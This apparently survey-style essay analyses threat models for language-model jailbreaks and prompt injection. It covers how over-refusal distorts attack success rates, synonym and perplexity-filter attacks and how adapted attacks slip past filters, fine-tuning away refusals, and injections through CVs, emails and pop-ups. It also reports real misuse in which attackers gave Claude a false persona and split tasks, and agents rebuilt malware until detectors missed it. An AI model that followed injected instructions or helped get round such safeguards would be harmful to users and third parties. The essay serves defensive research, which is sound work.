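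In March 2026, OpenAI said it wants its models to follow its published rules and any applicable instructions, even when some people would object to the result. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a good reason to let users make many choices themselves, but it doesn't show where the firm limits should be. OpenAI still has to choose those limits, and anyone who builds a benchmark has to decide whether to adopt them.

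Any such policy also has to specify which requests a model should answer. Refusing one of these is called over-refusal. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. In the notation used for the global output constraint, a developer can add a second requirement that,

for every permitted request x, Pr[ the model refuses x ] ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small tolerance. This has the same purpose as accuracy on unaltered images, which image researchers could measure on a fixed test set with known labels. The permitted requests to a language model have no such boundary, and people disagree about which requests belong among them.

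Filters can over-refuse far less than the HarmBench classifier did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a set of filters against dangerous weapons content had raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At a million requests a day, this would mean about 3,800 more refusals, presumably most of them to people who wanted nothing dangerous.

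Raters may disagree about which refusals count as over-refusals. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to treat this as a possible sign of suicide risk, offer support and not name a shop. A rater who looked only at the question about rope might record an over-refusal, while one who agreed with OpenAI's reading would record a correct response.

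### How a policy becomes an attack success rate

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests and a developer's policy permits 20 of them. The developer's model follows the policy, so it answers those 20 and refuses the other 80. If the judge counts every answer as harmful, the model has an attack success rate of 20% without any attack.

An attack then gets answers to eight of the 80 forbidden requests, which raises the rate to 28%. A stricter developer forbids all 100 requests, and the same attack gets 25 answers from its model.

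| | Permissive developer | Strict developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests permitted by the policy | 20 | 0 |
| Requests answered without an attack | 20 | 0 |
| Forbidden requests answered under attack | 8 of 80 | 25 of 100 |
| Attack success rate on the whole benchmark | 28% | 25% |
| Attack success rate on forbidden requests | 10% | 25% |

By the usual measure the permissive developer's model is slightly less robust. But the attack gets past its refusals much less often. If π is the share of requests that the policy permits, and r is the attack success rate on the forbidden ones, the reported rate is

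R = π + (1 − π) · r,

as long as the model answers everything it is permitted to answer. For the permissive developer, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28. Over-refusal would lower the figure. If the model wrongly refused five of the 20 permitted requests, its reported rate under attack would fall from 28% to 23%, below that of the strict developer's model, without any gain in security.

Schwinn and colleagues call alignment and robustness entangled. Alignment here is how a developer wants the model to behave, and robustness is how well that behaviour holds up under attack. They give the example of robustness benchmarks that include requests for copyrighted text and report one overall score. A model whose developer never tried to prevent copying loses points for robustness on these benchmarks, even if attacks don't change its behaviour.

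Running the benchmark without an attack and subtracting the result is not a sufficient correction. A model that answers 20 requests without an attack may do so because its policy permits them or because its safety training failed, and the replies look the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the difference only if they know the policy, and many policies are vague about individual requests. A published policy also describes what the developer wants, which may not match what its model does. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, and again when it reorganised its rules in 2026, that its models did not yet fully follow them.

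Another option is to take only the requests that a model refuses without an attack, and measure how many of them it answers under attack. This is closer to local robustness, since it compares the model's behaviour with and without the attack and requires no agreement about which answers are wrong. In the example, it gives the correct figures of 10% and 25%. But it ignores every request that the model answers without an attack, including those that its developer meant it to refuse. A model with very poor safety training could do well on this measure if the few requests it refused were the easiest to recognise.

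The two models are also tested on different requests. If the permissive developer forbids only the most blatant requests, the 80 it forbids may be easier to defend against than the 100 the strict developer forbids. A fair comparison would use only the requests that both developers forbid and report over-refusal separately under each developer's policy.

### Testing one kind of harm at a time

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to test each type of harm separately instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one evaluation. They propose narrow benchmarks, such as one in which the attacker tries to make a model use slurs. A program can detect slurs far more reliably than it can judge harm in general, and different researchers can reproduce its results. Narrow benchmarks also expose researchers to less disturbing material.

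Reporting a separate score for each category would solve the problem in the worked example if the 20 permitted requests were all for song lyrics. The benchmark would report 20 out of 20 for copyright and 8 out of 80 for everything else, and readers could ignore the copyright score for a developer that permits copying. Separate scores would help less if the 20 were dual-use questions spread across security, chemistry and biology, because each category would then mix permitted and forbidden requests, and somebody would still have to check them one by one.

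The main objection is that developers have to enforce their whole policy at once. Suppose a developer builds ten filters, one for each type of harm, and each wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests. Each filter might look acceptable when tested alone, but if their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of ordinary requests. In practice the mistakes will probably overlap more than that, which would make the total smaller, but the developer can't tell how much smaller from ten separate tests.

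Narrow tests can also miss attacks. Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss the danger of a false sense of security, citing findings that putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely was enough to jailbreak most of the leading models of the time. People discovered these weaknesses by experimenting with real models, while automatic attacks had not revealed them. An attacker may also present a request that one rule forbids as a task that another rule permits, such as translating supplied text, and a benchmark confined to one rule would contain no such case.

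Schwinn and colleagues offer narrow tests as a complement to broad ones, so their proposal survives the objection, but the objection does limit what a good result on a narrow test can support. A test about slurs can show that one attack algorithm is better than another, or that a defence fails even when nobody disputes the definition of harm. A developer that wants to call its whole product safe also needs to test the complete policy, with every filter running and permitted requests mixed with forbidden ones.

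## Which inputs the attacker may use

A list of forbidden requests defines the attacker's goal, but a threat model must also specify which inputs the attacker may use. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues divided the range of possibilities into five "action spaces". The Lp ball used in image research is near one end of this range, and the unrestricted prompt of a jailbreak is near the other.

### Five action spaces

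| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that a person cannot see any difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face recognition camera while guards look on |
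| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to start from footage of it, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only want to see the fight. A spammer can write a new email from scratch, as long as it advertises the product.

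Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and did not find one. Subtlety often helped, but an attacker who couldn't be subtle usually had other options. For instance, many papers imagined an attacker making tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misread it, but knocking the sign over would be easier.

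Lp attacks come closest to making indistinguishable changes, while most jailbreaks use unconstrained input. A content-constrained attack restricts the input, whereas a jailbreak attacker's need for a particular answer restricts only the reply. A nonsense string that produced the answer would serve the attacker as well as a polite question. The prompt has to look unsuspicious only if a person or program screens it for odd text.

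### The Lp ball as a stand-in for "looks the same"

Nobody has a formula for whether two pictures look the same to a person, so image researchers used Lp distance, which often doesn't match what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but in most pictures it changes many colour values, so the Lp distance is large in any norm. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original in L2 distance even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks obviously different. Raising ε doesn't help, because a larger ball also includes more pictures that look obviously different.

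Gilmer and colleagues showed how much the choice of allowed inputs matters using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tested the strongest defended classifier of the time, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the background by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a single line across the image at a random angle and tried a new angle if the classifier still got the digit right. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

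*RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for image defences, gives the usual justification for the Lp ball, which is that it provides a necessary but not sufficient test. An attacker who may change a picture in any way that preserves its content may also change it very slightly. A classifier that fails inside the ball therefore fails against this stronger attacker too, but one that passes may still fail outside the ball, as the MNIST classifier did. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument, but say only that failure inside the ball "almost certainly" implies failure under more realistic conditions.

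Passing this test can also make a classifier easier to attack in other ways. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Going by the error rates in Bunzel's comparison, this attacker would need about 16 pictures on average to fool the most robust CIFAR-10 model, and about 200 to fool the best undefended one.

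### Limits on changes to text

Before chatbots became common, most research on text attacks concerned classifiers, such as programs that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The Lp ball did not transfer well to this work. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reader can always see that a word has changed, so no altered text is strictly indistinguishable from the original.

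Researchers therefore needed another way to define when two texts are close. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that keep a text looking similar from attacks that keep its meaning. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), earlier work mostly limited how much of the text changed, while later work tried to measure the change in meaning.

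A common measure of visible change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Morris and colleagues give an example of a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, which a classifier correctly labeled negative. Changing "film" to "films", an edit distance of one, made the classifier label it positive. But a single edit can also reverse a text's meaning, as when "not good" becomes "now good", and then the classifier should change its label.

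Synonym swaps were meant to avoid this problem. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a classifier of film reviews by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a word at random and find its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which the researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.
2. Keep the four candidates that a language model considers most likely in that position.
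3. Insert the candidate that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

The program kept 60 altered versions of each review at a time, combined the more successful ones, and continued for up to 20 rounds. It could change at most 20% of the words. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average, for example by replacing "terrible" with "horrific". Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their judgments matched the original label. This check mattered because an attack is pointless if the change also alters the correct answer, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) explains.

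Morris and colleagues got less favorable results when they asked readers whether the changes had preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the attack of Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70 and a similar attack, TextFooler, scored 3.28. Morris and colleagues thought the minimum should be 4. In one case, TextFooler had turned praise for a riveting and romantic "ride" into a description of "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier labeled the new version negative, which was arguably correct. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

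This effort served to keep the correct label fixed and, in some cases, to keep a reader from noticing the change. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) objected in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many real attackers don't care whether anyone notices. For example, someone posting abuse on a social network can use obvious misspellings, as long as the message gets past the automatic filter and people still understand it.

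To imitate such people, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple attack that inserts spaces, swaps letters and adds irrelevant friendly words. Against a classifier of abusive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per tweet, compared with 9.9% and 107 queries for one synonym attack. An older attack based on misspellings succeeded 85.4% of the time. The simple attack got only 1.1% of messages past a spam classifier.

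Someone posting abuse still has to preserve the message, because the input itself does the harm. A jailbreak attacker doesn't have even this constraint, because the harm is in the model's reply and often nobody else reads the prompt. In that case, limiting the attacker to synonym swaps or a small edit distance would preserve nothing that matters to the attacker or the defender.

### A limit based on pairs of tokens

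Although Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no meaningful limit, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They restrict the attacker to prompts that resemble ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which they calculate from a table of n-gram counts instead of a neural network. The limit is therefore the same for every target model, anyone can look up which part of a prompt exceeded the limit, and there is no second network to attack.

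An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens. Boreiko and colleagues chose bigrams, or pairs of tokens, because many longer sequences in ordinary text never occur in the corpus, which makes ordinary text harder to tell from gibberish.

1. Count pairs. The researchers used a corpus of one trillion tokens from web pages, books, Reddit, scientific papers and computer code. The probability that token w₂ follows token w₁ is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times w₁ occurs: P(w₂ | w₁) = C(w₁, w₂) / C(w₁). They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the corpus doesn't get a probability of zero.
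2. Slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities, (1/P₁ · 1/P₂ · … · 1/P₇)^(1/7).
3. Set the threshold. The researchers computed the perplexity of ten million windows of ordinary text that they had not used for the counts, and chose the value that 99.9% of them stay below, which is 38,276.
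4. Reject any prompt with a window above the threshold.

If each pair in a window has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000 and the window passes easily. Suppose one pair is replaced with a combination that never occurs in the corpus, although its first token occurs a billion times. That pair has a probability of about one in a billion, and the perplexity rises to about 7,200, which still passes. With two such pairs it is about 52,000, and the filter rejects the prompt. An attacker can therefore use an occasional strange combination, but not several close together. The window also blocks the method that Kim and colleagues used against a perplexity filter in the Purple Problem, where copies of a dull story lowered the average over the whole prompt.

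"Ordinary text" here means mostly English text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 29.0% of the German ones, and none of the Chinese ones. It rejected only one of the English originals. A company would have to build a new table to use this filter for Finnish customers.

### Counting the attacker's computation

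Boreiko and colleagues also report how much computation each attack needs, counted in floating point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations on two numbers. This count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware, as running time would, and it includes the work of any other model that helps write the prompt, which a count of queries would leave out. They estimate that running a model takes 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) FLOPs, and assume that computing gradients adds twice that amount.

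Processing 500 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOPs. The strongest attack in the study needed a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per request against Llama 2 7B without a filter, nearly 5,000 times as many. With the filter, it needed 5.2 × 10¹⁶.

This measure does not account for attacks that someone else has already found. A person who copies a working jailbreak from a website uses no FLOPs, and two of the five attacks in the study start from ready-made prompts without counting the effort that went into them. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably patch published jailbreaks, so these soon lose their value. That may be true of a company's own service, but developers cannot patch a copy of a model that a user has already downloaded.

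### How the attacks performed

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open models with the 300 English requests. Each model also had a system prompt (standing instructions from its operator) that told it to be safe. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Attack | What it searches for | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | A suffix inside a ready-made template, by random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
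| GCG | A suffix, guided by gradients | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text to put before the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | A rewording of the request by another model | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix made of likely tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

If the researchers had only filtered the original attacks, AutoDAN would have ranked first and PRS last. But they also adapted each attack to consider only text that passes the filter, which returned PRS and GCG to the top and gave the same ranking as without a filter. The adapted suffixes stayed just within the filter's limit, with a median perplexity of 36,045, compared with about 12 million for the original PRS suffixes. Similarly, projected gradient descent often leaves a colour value at the edge of the Lp ball.

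Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching over tokens works better than having a language model write fluent prompts. However, part of the success of PRS, one of the token-search attacks, may come from its ready-made template. PRS and GCG both search for a suffix, but only PRS puts it inside such a template, and the gap between their results is large.

A stricter threshold has more effect. When the researchers set it so that 95% of ordinary windows pass, PRS had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% at the original threshold, though they used only 50 requests for this test. An operator who used the stricter threshold would also reject far more ordinary text.

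### What a limit makes possible, and what it leaves out

Testing attacks under the same limits can show whether one attack's higher success rate came from a better search or from looser limits. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but it accepted less similar words as synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, the older genetic search did better.

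A limit can also make proofs possible. A text of 50 lowercase letters has only 1,250 variants that differ by one letter, so a defender can check them all. For larger edit distances, Morris and colleagues mention a method that computes bounds on a classifier's output over the whole set of variants. The N-gram limit leaves the attacker far more inputs. Even if each token had only ten permitted successors, an attacker could continue a prompt by 20 tokens in 10²⁰ ways, and Boreiko and colleagues offer no proof that covers them.

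The study's main omission is fluent attacks written by people, which pass the filter because they are ordinary text. The fluent attacks that did poorly in the table were machine-generated. Rando and colleagues argue that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automatic methods do, using role play, persuasion and long conversations. Boreiko and colleagues allow the attacker only one message, which rules out conversations.

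Testing within the N-gram limit, like testing within the Lp ball, can thus show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. A real attacker could send the same prompt that made the model fail, but a model that passes may still be jailbroken by a well-told story. The limit describes a real attacker only if the operator runs the filter.

### Attackers who change the weights

Many developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who runs such a model on their own computer can switch off the filter, delete the system prompt, write the first words of the model's reply, or change the model itself. For example, they can fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing, or prune it by removing selected weights, such as those that matter most for refusals.

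Research on image attacks normally excludes changes to the model itself, for good reason. Suppose an office door opens when a classifier recognises an employee's face. A burglar could download the same classifier and fine-tune it to accept everyone, but the door uses a different copy and would stay shut. To get in, the burglar would have to replace the copy that controls the door, and anyone with that much access could probably open the door directly.

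Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model doesn't need to affect anyone else's copy, because the text is equally useful wherever the model runs. This is true even if fine-tuning has badly damaged the model's unrelated abilities, such as French and arithmetic.

Some researchers therefore try to build models that resist fine-tuning, or remove dangerous knowledge from the weights so that nothing can be recovered. Rando and colleagues consider these defences much harder to test than defences against altered images. The tester has to search over the weights as well as the input, often with a thousand times as many numbers to adjust, and has to choose the training examples, step size and length of training. If the attack fails, the tester may have chosen these badly. Attackers have broken many of the proposed defences by changing both the input and the weights. A model's weights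 may also still contain a fact that the model can't state in normal use.

An attacker with a private copy of the model would have no reason to keep its weights inside an Lp ball around the original weights. A limit on computation and training data would be more realistic, because the attacker needs resources to obtain both. If undoing the safeguards took as much computation and data as training a similar model from scratch, the published weights would give the attacker little advantage.

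## Who attacks, and who is harmed

What an attacker needs to do also depends on who they are. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of attacker on language models: a malicious user, who attacks with a jailbreak, and a malicious third party, who takes no part in the conversation and attacks with a prompt injection. For instance, if an assistant handles someone's email, a stranger can send a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox.

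Long before chatbots, researchers studied a third situation called evasion, in which an outsider tries to get something past a filter, as spammers and malware authors do. The table compares all three situations.

| | Evasion | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider, such as a spammer | The user | Someone whose text the model reads |
| Deceived | The filter | The model and any filters around it | The model, and often the user |
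| Harmed | The people behind the filter | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually the user |
| Need for stealth | Depends on who else sees the input | None | Often, because the user may be watching |
| What the defender can do | Update the filter, add human checks, raise the attacker's costs | Train the model to refuse, filter its replies, ban the user | Limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text |

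In evasion, how much stealth an attacker needs depends on whether onlookers are on his side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side, while guards beside a face recognition camera oppose the intruder. Gilmer and colleagues add an intermediate case in which someone posts intimate pictures of another person as harassment, and the people who see them neither help the attacker nor try to stop him.

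A filter doesn't always have to stop every attacker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors where few attackers have much reason to try to fool them, even though the companies assume a determined attacker could. A developer can reason the same way about jailbreaks for erotica, but hardly about jailbreaks for growing a pathogen.

The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what the user could have done without it. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the other three don't count. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell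 would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same output scores zero. By contrast, whether a perturbed picture of a cat is mislabeled doesn't depend on what other tools exist.

### Tests without an attacker

Researchers sometimes look for worst-case inputs without any attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues compare this to testing a self-driving car in the worst possible conditions even if nobody would want to make it crash. Their own experiments were mostly of this kind, testing whether any input, from meaningless text to a clever story, could make a model produce a toxic word. They kept one realistic limit by not letting the attacker alter the earlier conversation or the markers that separate its turns.

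A tester has nobody to deceive, so stealth is irrelevant, and can use model weights and computing power that few criminals would have. A successful search shows that a bad input exists, but not that anyone would find it. The existence of a bad input may be enough to matter if the stakes are high. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who fear that advanced models could threaten humanity's existence, in which case even one failure might be devastating.

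Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether it is about a real security problem or about understanding models, and they want readers to judge it by that aim. An attack that takes days of computation and works on one small model may be useless to a criminal but still a good way to measure that model. A role-play prompt that people copy from a forum can be a security problem even if it teaches researchers nothing new.

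### Trusted instructions and untrusted data

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that many people who wrote about prompt injection were describing jailbreaks. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how an online discussion with Willison and others changed its writer's mind about the difference.

In the definition quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, and the attack is in the untrusted text. Willison named it after SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a database command into a form and the database executes it.

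Willison's definition and the one based on roles can classify the same attack differently. Suppose a user of a translation app enters a request for a poem instead of text to translate, and gets a poem. This is prompt injection under Willison's definition, because the app joined the user's text to its own instructions. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, the attacker is a user and there is no third party, so the definition based on roles does not count it as prompt injection. The definition based on roles is more useful for working out who is harmed, and Willison's is more useful for finding a fix.

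Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent defence. In the article's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's instructions and the CV reach the model as one string of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

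Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. One reason may be that models judge who is speaking partly by style, so an attacker who imitates a trusted speaker gains some of that speaker's authority. Willison describes research on attacks that imitate the style a model expects from a particular speaker, for example by inventing a policy that permits a forbidden answer. When the researchers reworded the attacks to remove this style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

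David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model. One rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model which processes a party's text should have only that party's privileges. If A(p) is the set of actions that party p may take, and the model has read text by parties p₁ to pₖ, the rule amounts to

permitted actions = A(user) ∩ A(p₁) ∩ … ∩ A(pₖ).

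Suppose a user may send email and pay bills from their own accounts, and a stranger may do neither. Once the assistant has read an email from the stranger, it can still summarise the message for the user, but it cannot reply or pay the attached invoice, however persuasive the email is, because a program enforces the rule without interpreting any text. This also prevents the assistant from doing some of the work the user wanted it for.

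The rule gives no protection against a jailbreak, because the user is the only party and the formula reduces to A(user). The developer could treat its own standing instructions as trusted and the user's message as untrusted, but a chatbot that ignored instructions in the user's message would be useless. So the developer has to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones, which brings back the disagreements about what counts as harm.

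### How to tell whether an attack worked

Rando and colleagues note that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as sending an email without permission, so testers can measure success directly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models that browse websites for a user. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page and wants the model to download a file, type something into a fake sign-in form or grant a permission. The researchers determined whether each attack succeeded from page addresses, the model's actions and the website's log of requests, without needing a judge to rate the harmfulness of a text. They also recorded whether the model reached the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the harmful action.

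Some injections aim to change a judgment rather than trigger an action. The applicant with the hidden sentence wants a higher score, but a high score alone doesn't show that the attack worked, because the applicant may deserve it. A tester can score the CV with and without the sentence and attribute any difference to the attack. This resembles local robustness in image research, with the clean CV as the original input. The comparison works because the hidden sentence, like a small change to a picture, leaves the right answer unchanged. If the applicant invented a degree instead, the right score would rise, and the deception would be an ordinary lie that a human recruiter might also believe.

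Jailbreaks can also lead to actions, now that users have models run programs for them. A tester can easily see whether a model broke into a server. It is harder to tell whether the break-in was legitimate, because security firms break into their clients' servers to find weaknesses. Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It chose to block such work altogether in Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. With prompt injection, the user's own task usually settles what was authorised, so a download is unauthorised if the user only asked for the price of a television.

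### Whom the defender can identify

Someone who jailbreaks a model through a company's service has an account, which the company can monitor and close. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the company's bans. Closing accounts is most useful when an attacker needs many attempts.

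The account used in an attack doesn't always identify the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole keys to AI services while breaking into companies. They used one of the keys, which belonged to a victim's account, for about three weeks to attack more organisations.

In prompt injection, the account usually belongs to the user whom the attacker is trying to harm, so banning it would punish the victim. The attacker may be an anonymous commenter on a website who has never had an account with the model's developer. Some attackers can be identified, such as a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV that has their name on it.

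A jailbreak does not need to be hidden from the user, who is the attacker, but an injection may fail if the user notices it and stops the model. This is why the applicant hides the sentence. The pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' tests were visible but looked like ordinary notices, and the screen did not show the address behind the button.

Gilmer and colleagues described a similar attack in 2018, before the term prompt injection existed. In their example, a voicemail or television advertisement contains sounds that a voice assistant takes as a command, such as to unlock a house or buy something. The attacker needs the sound to seem innocent only if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't reply aloud, because a reply would alert the listener anyway.

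### Hard cases

Some attacks do not fit neatly into either category. Carlini and colleagues mention that an honest user might copy text from a website into a chatbot, unaware that it contains instructions. This is prompt injection if classified by role, because the author of the text is the attacker and the user is the victim. But the text arrives in the user's own message, so a program that gives every word of that message the user's authority offers no protection.

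This kind of copying is common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. Of those who used them at work, 39.3% shared text, documents or other material that they had not created, and 23.6% had given a chatbot access to another program, such as a calendar or email. About 12% did both, which is the riskiest combination because hidden instructions in the material could then reach the other program. Most of the material was presumably harmless. The survey measured how many people could be exposed to an attack and did not count actual attacks.

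A different problem arises when the user wants the model to follow instructions from elsewhere. Someone may ask an agent to install a program according to the guide on its website. The guide is untrusted text, but the agent can't do the job without following it. Zhang and colleagues exploit the same difficulty with their pop-ups, because real websites also ask visitors to sign in again or prove that they are human. The rule about privileges still applies here, but it may prevent the agent from doing the task. David C accepts this consequence and says that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

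An attacker can also combine the two attacks. A prankster could hide text on a web page that makes a company's chatbot insult whoever asks about the page. This is a prompt injection because a third party wrote the text and the chatbot read it from a web page, but it produces content the developer wanted to prevent, as a jailbreak does. The developer can use defences against both attacks, since a filter on the chatbot's replies works regardless of who caused the insult.

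Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer may not count as an attacker, since they aren't abusing a company's service. If they want a gory scene for a novel, it is hard to name a victim. If they want help with a weapon, the possible victims are the same as for a jailbreak of a company's chatbot. But even if the prompt and reply are identical to those in a commercial chat, the developer has no account to close and can rely only on what it did before releasing the weights.

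### Who attempts jailbreaks, and by what means

Many people who try to get around a refusal are ordinary users. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 231 people, about a quarter of the sample, said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. The rate was about 32% among men and 16% among women. Entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting particular information were almost equally common reasons. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

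The survey counts any attempt to overcome a refusal, so it includes people who merely explained themselves better. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of these attempts, and suggest that many users were exploring a new technology. The answers are self-reported and come from 2024, when models may have refused different requests than they do now.

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-reporting, but researchers must decide which ones are jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses 2.2 million conversations, including some from hacking events, to compare jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a small language model. Nearly all the differences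 were negligible. The largest was in length. Ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary message in about 60% of random pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

From this, Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on their complexity. That conclusion is much less secure because of how they defined a jailbreak. They counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic scorer rated the user's messages toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's replies toxic too. Successful jailbreaks therefore include cases where a user swears at a chatbot and gets a rude answer, but may exclude cases where a user politely tricks it into describing a bomb.

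*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on jailbreak conversations that annotators labelled by technique, often with several labels each. Role play was the most common technique in attacks that combined techniques, with 331 occurrences, followed by attempts to make the model ignore its context (244) and harmless-looking cover stories (240). Cover stories were the most common in attacks that used a single technique.

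More serious attackers have used similar methods. In September 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work. According to Longterm Wiki's *How hackers turned Claude Code into a cyber weapon*, the attackers got past the safeguards by giving the model a false persona and splitting the operation into smaller tasks. In its report on the period from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions among those who misused its models. The company selected these cases as the most notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical offender. Some of the misuse may not have needed a jailbreak, since a request to sort a large set of files looks much the same whether or not the files are stolen.

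None of the techniques in these accounts requires gradients, which an attacker with only black-box access to a commercial model cannot compute. Grosse and Ebert expect ordinary users and many real attackers to rely on simple rules of thumb. Gradient attacks could still be in use without appearing in this evidence, because someone could compute a suffix on an open model and paste it into a commercial one, and the log would contain only the resulting text.

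Real attackers do use automatic search, however. In Anthropic's 2026 report, an espionage group that the company links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again until nothing detected it. This is evasion in the old sense, with Claude as the attacker's tool and the malware detector as the target. The agents needed to know only whether the detector flagged each new version, not how it worked.

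## Attackers who can try again and learn from the replies

Many people who jailbreak chatbots also work by trial and error. After a refusal, they reword the request, start a new conversation or ask for only part of the answer.

Such an attacker follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next message from everything that has happened so far. If xᵢ is the i-th message and yᵢ the reply to it, a policy σ gives

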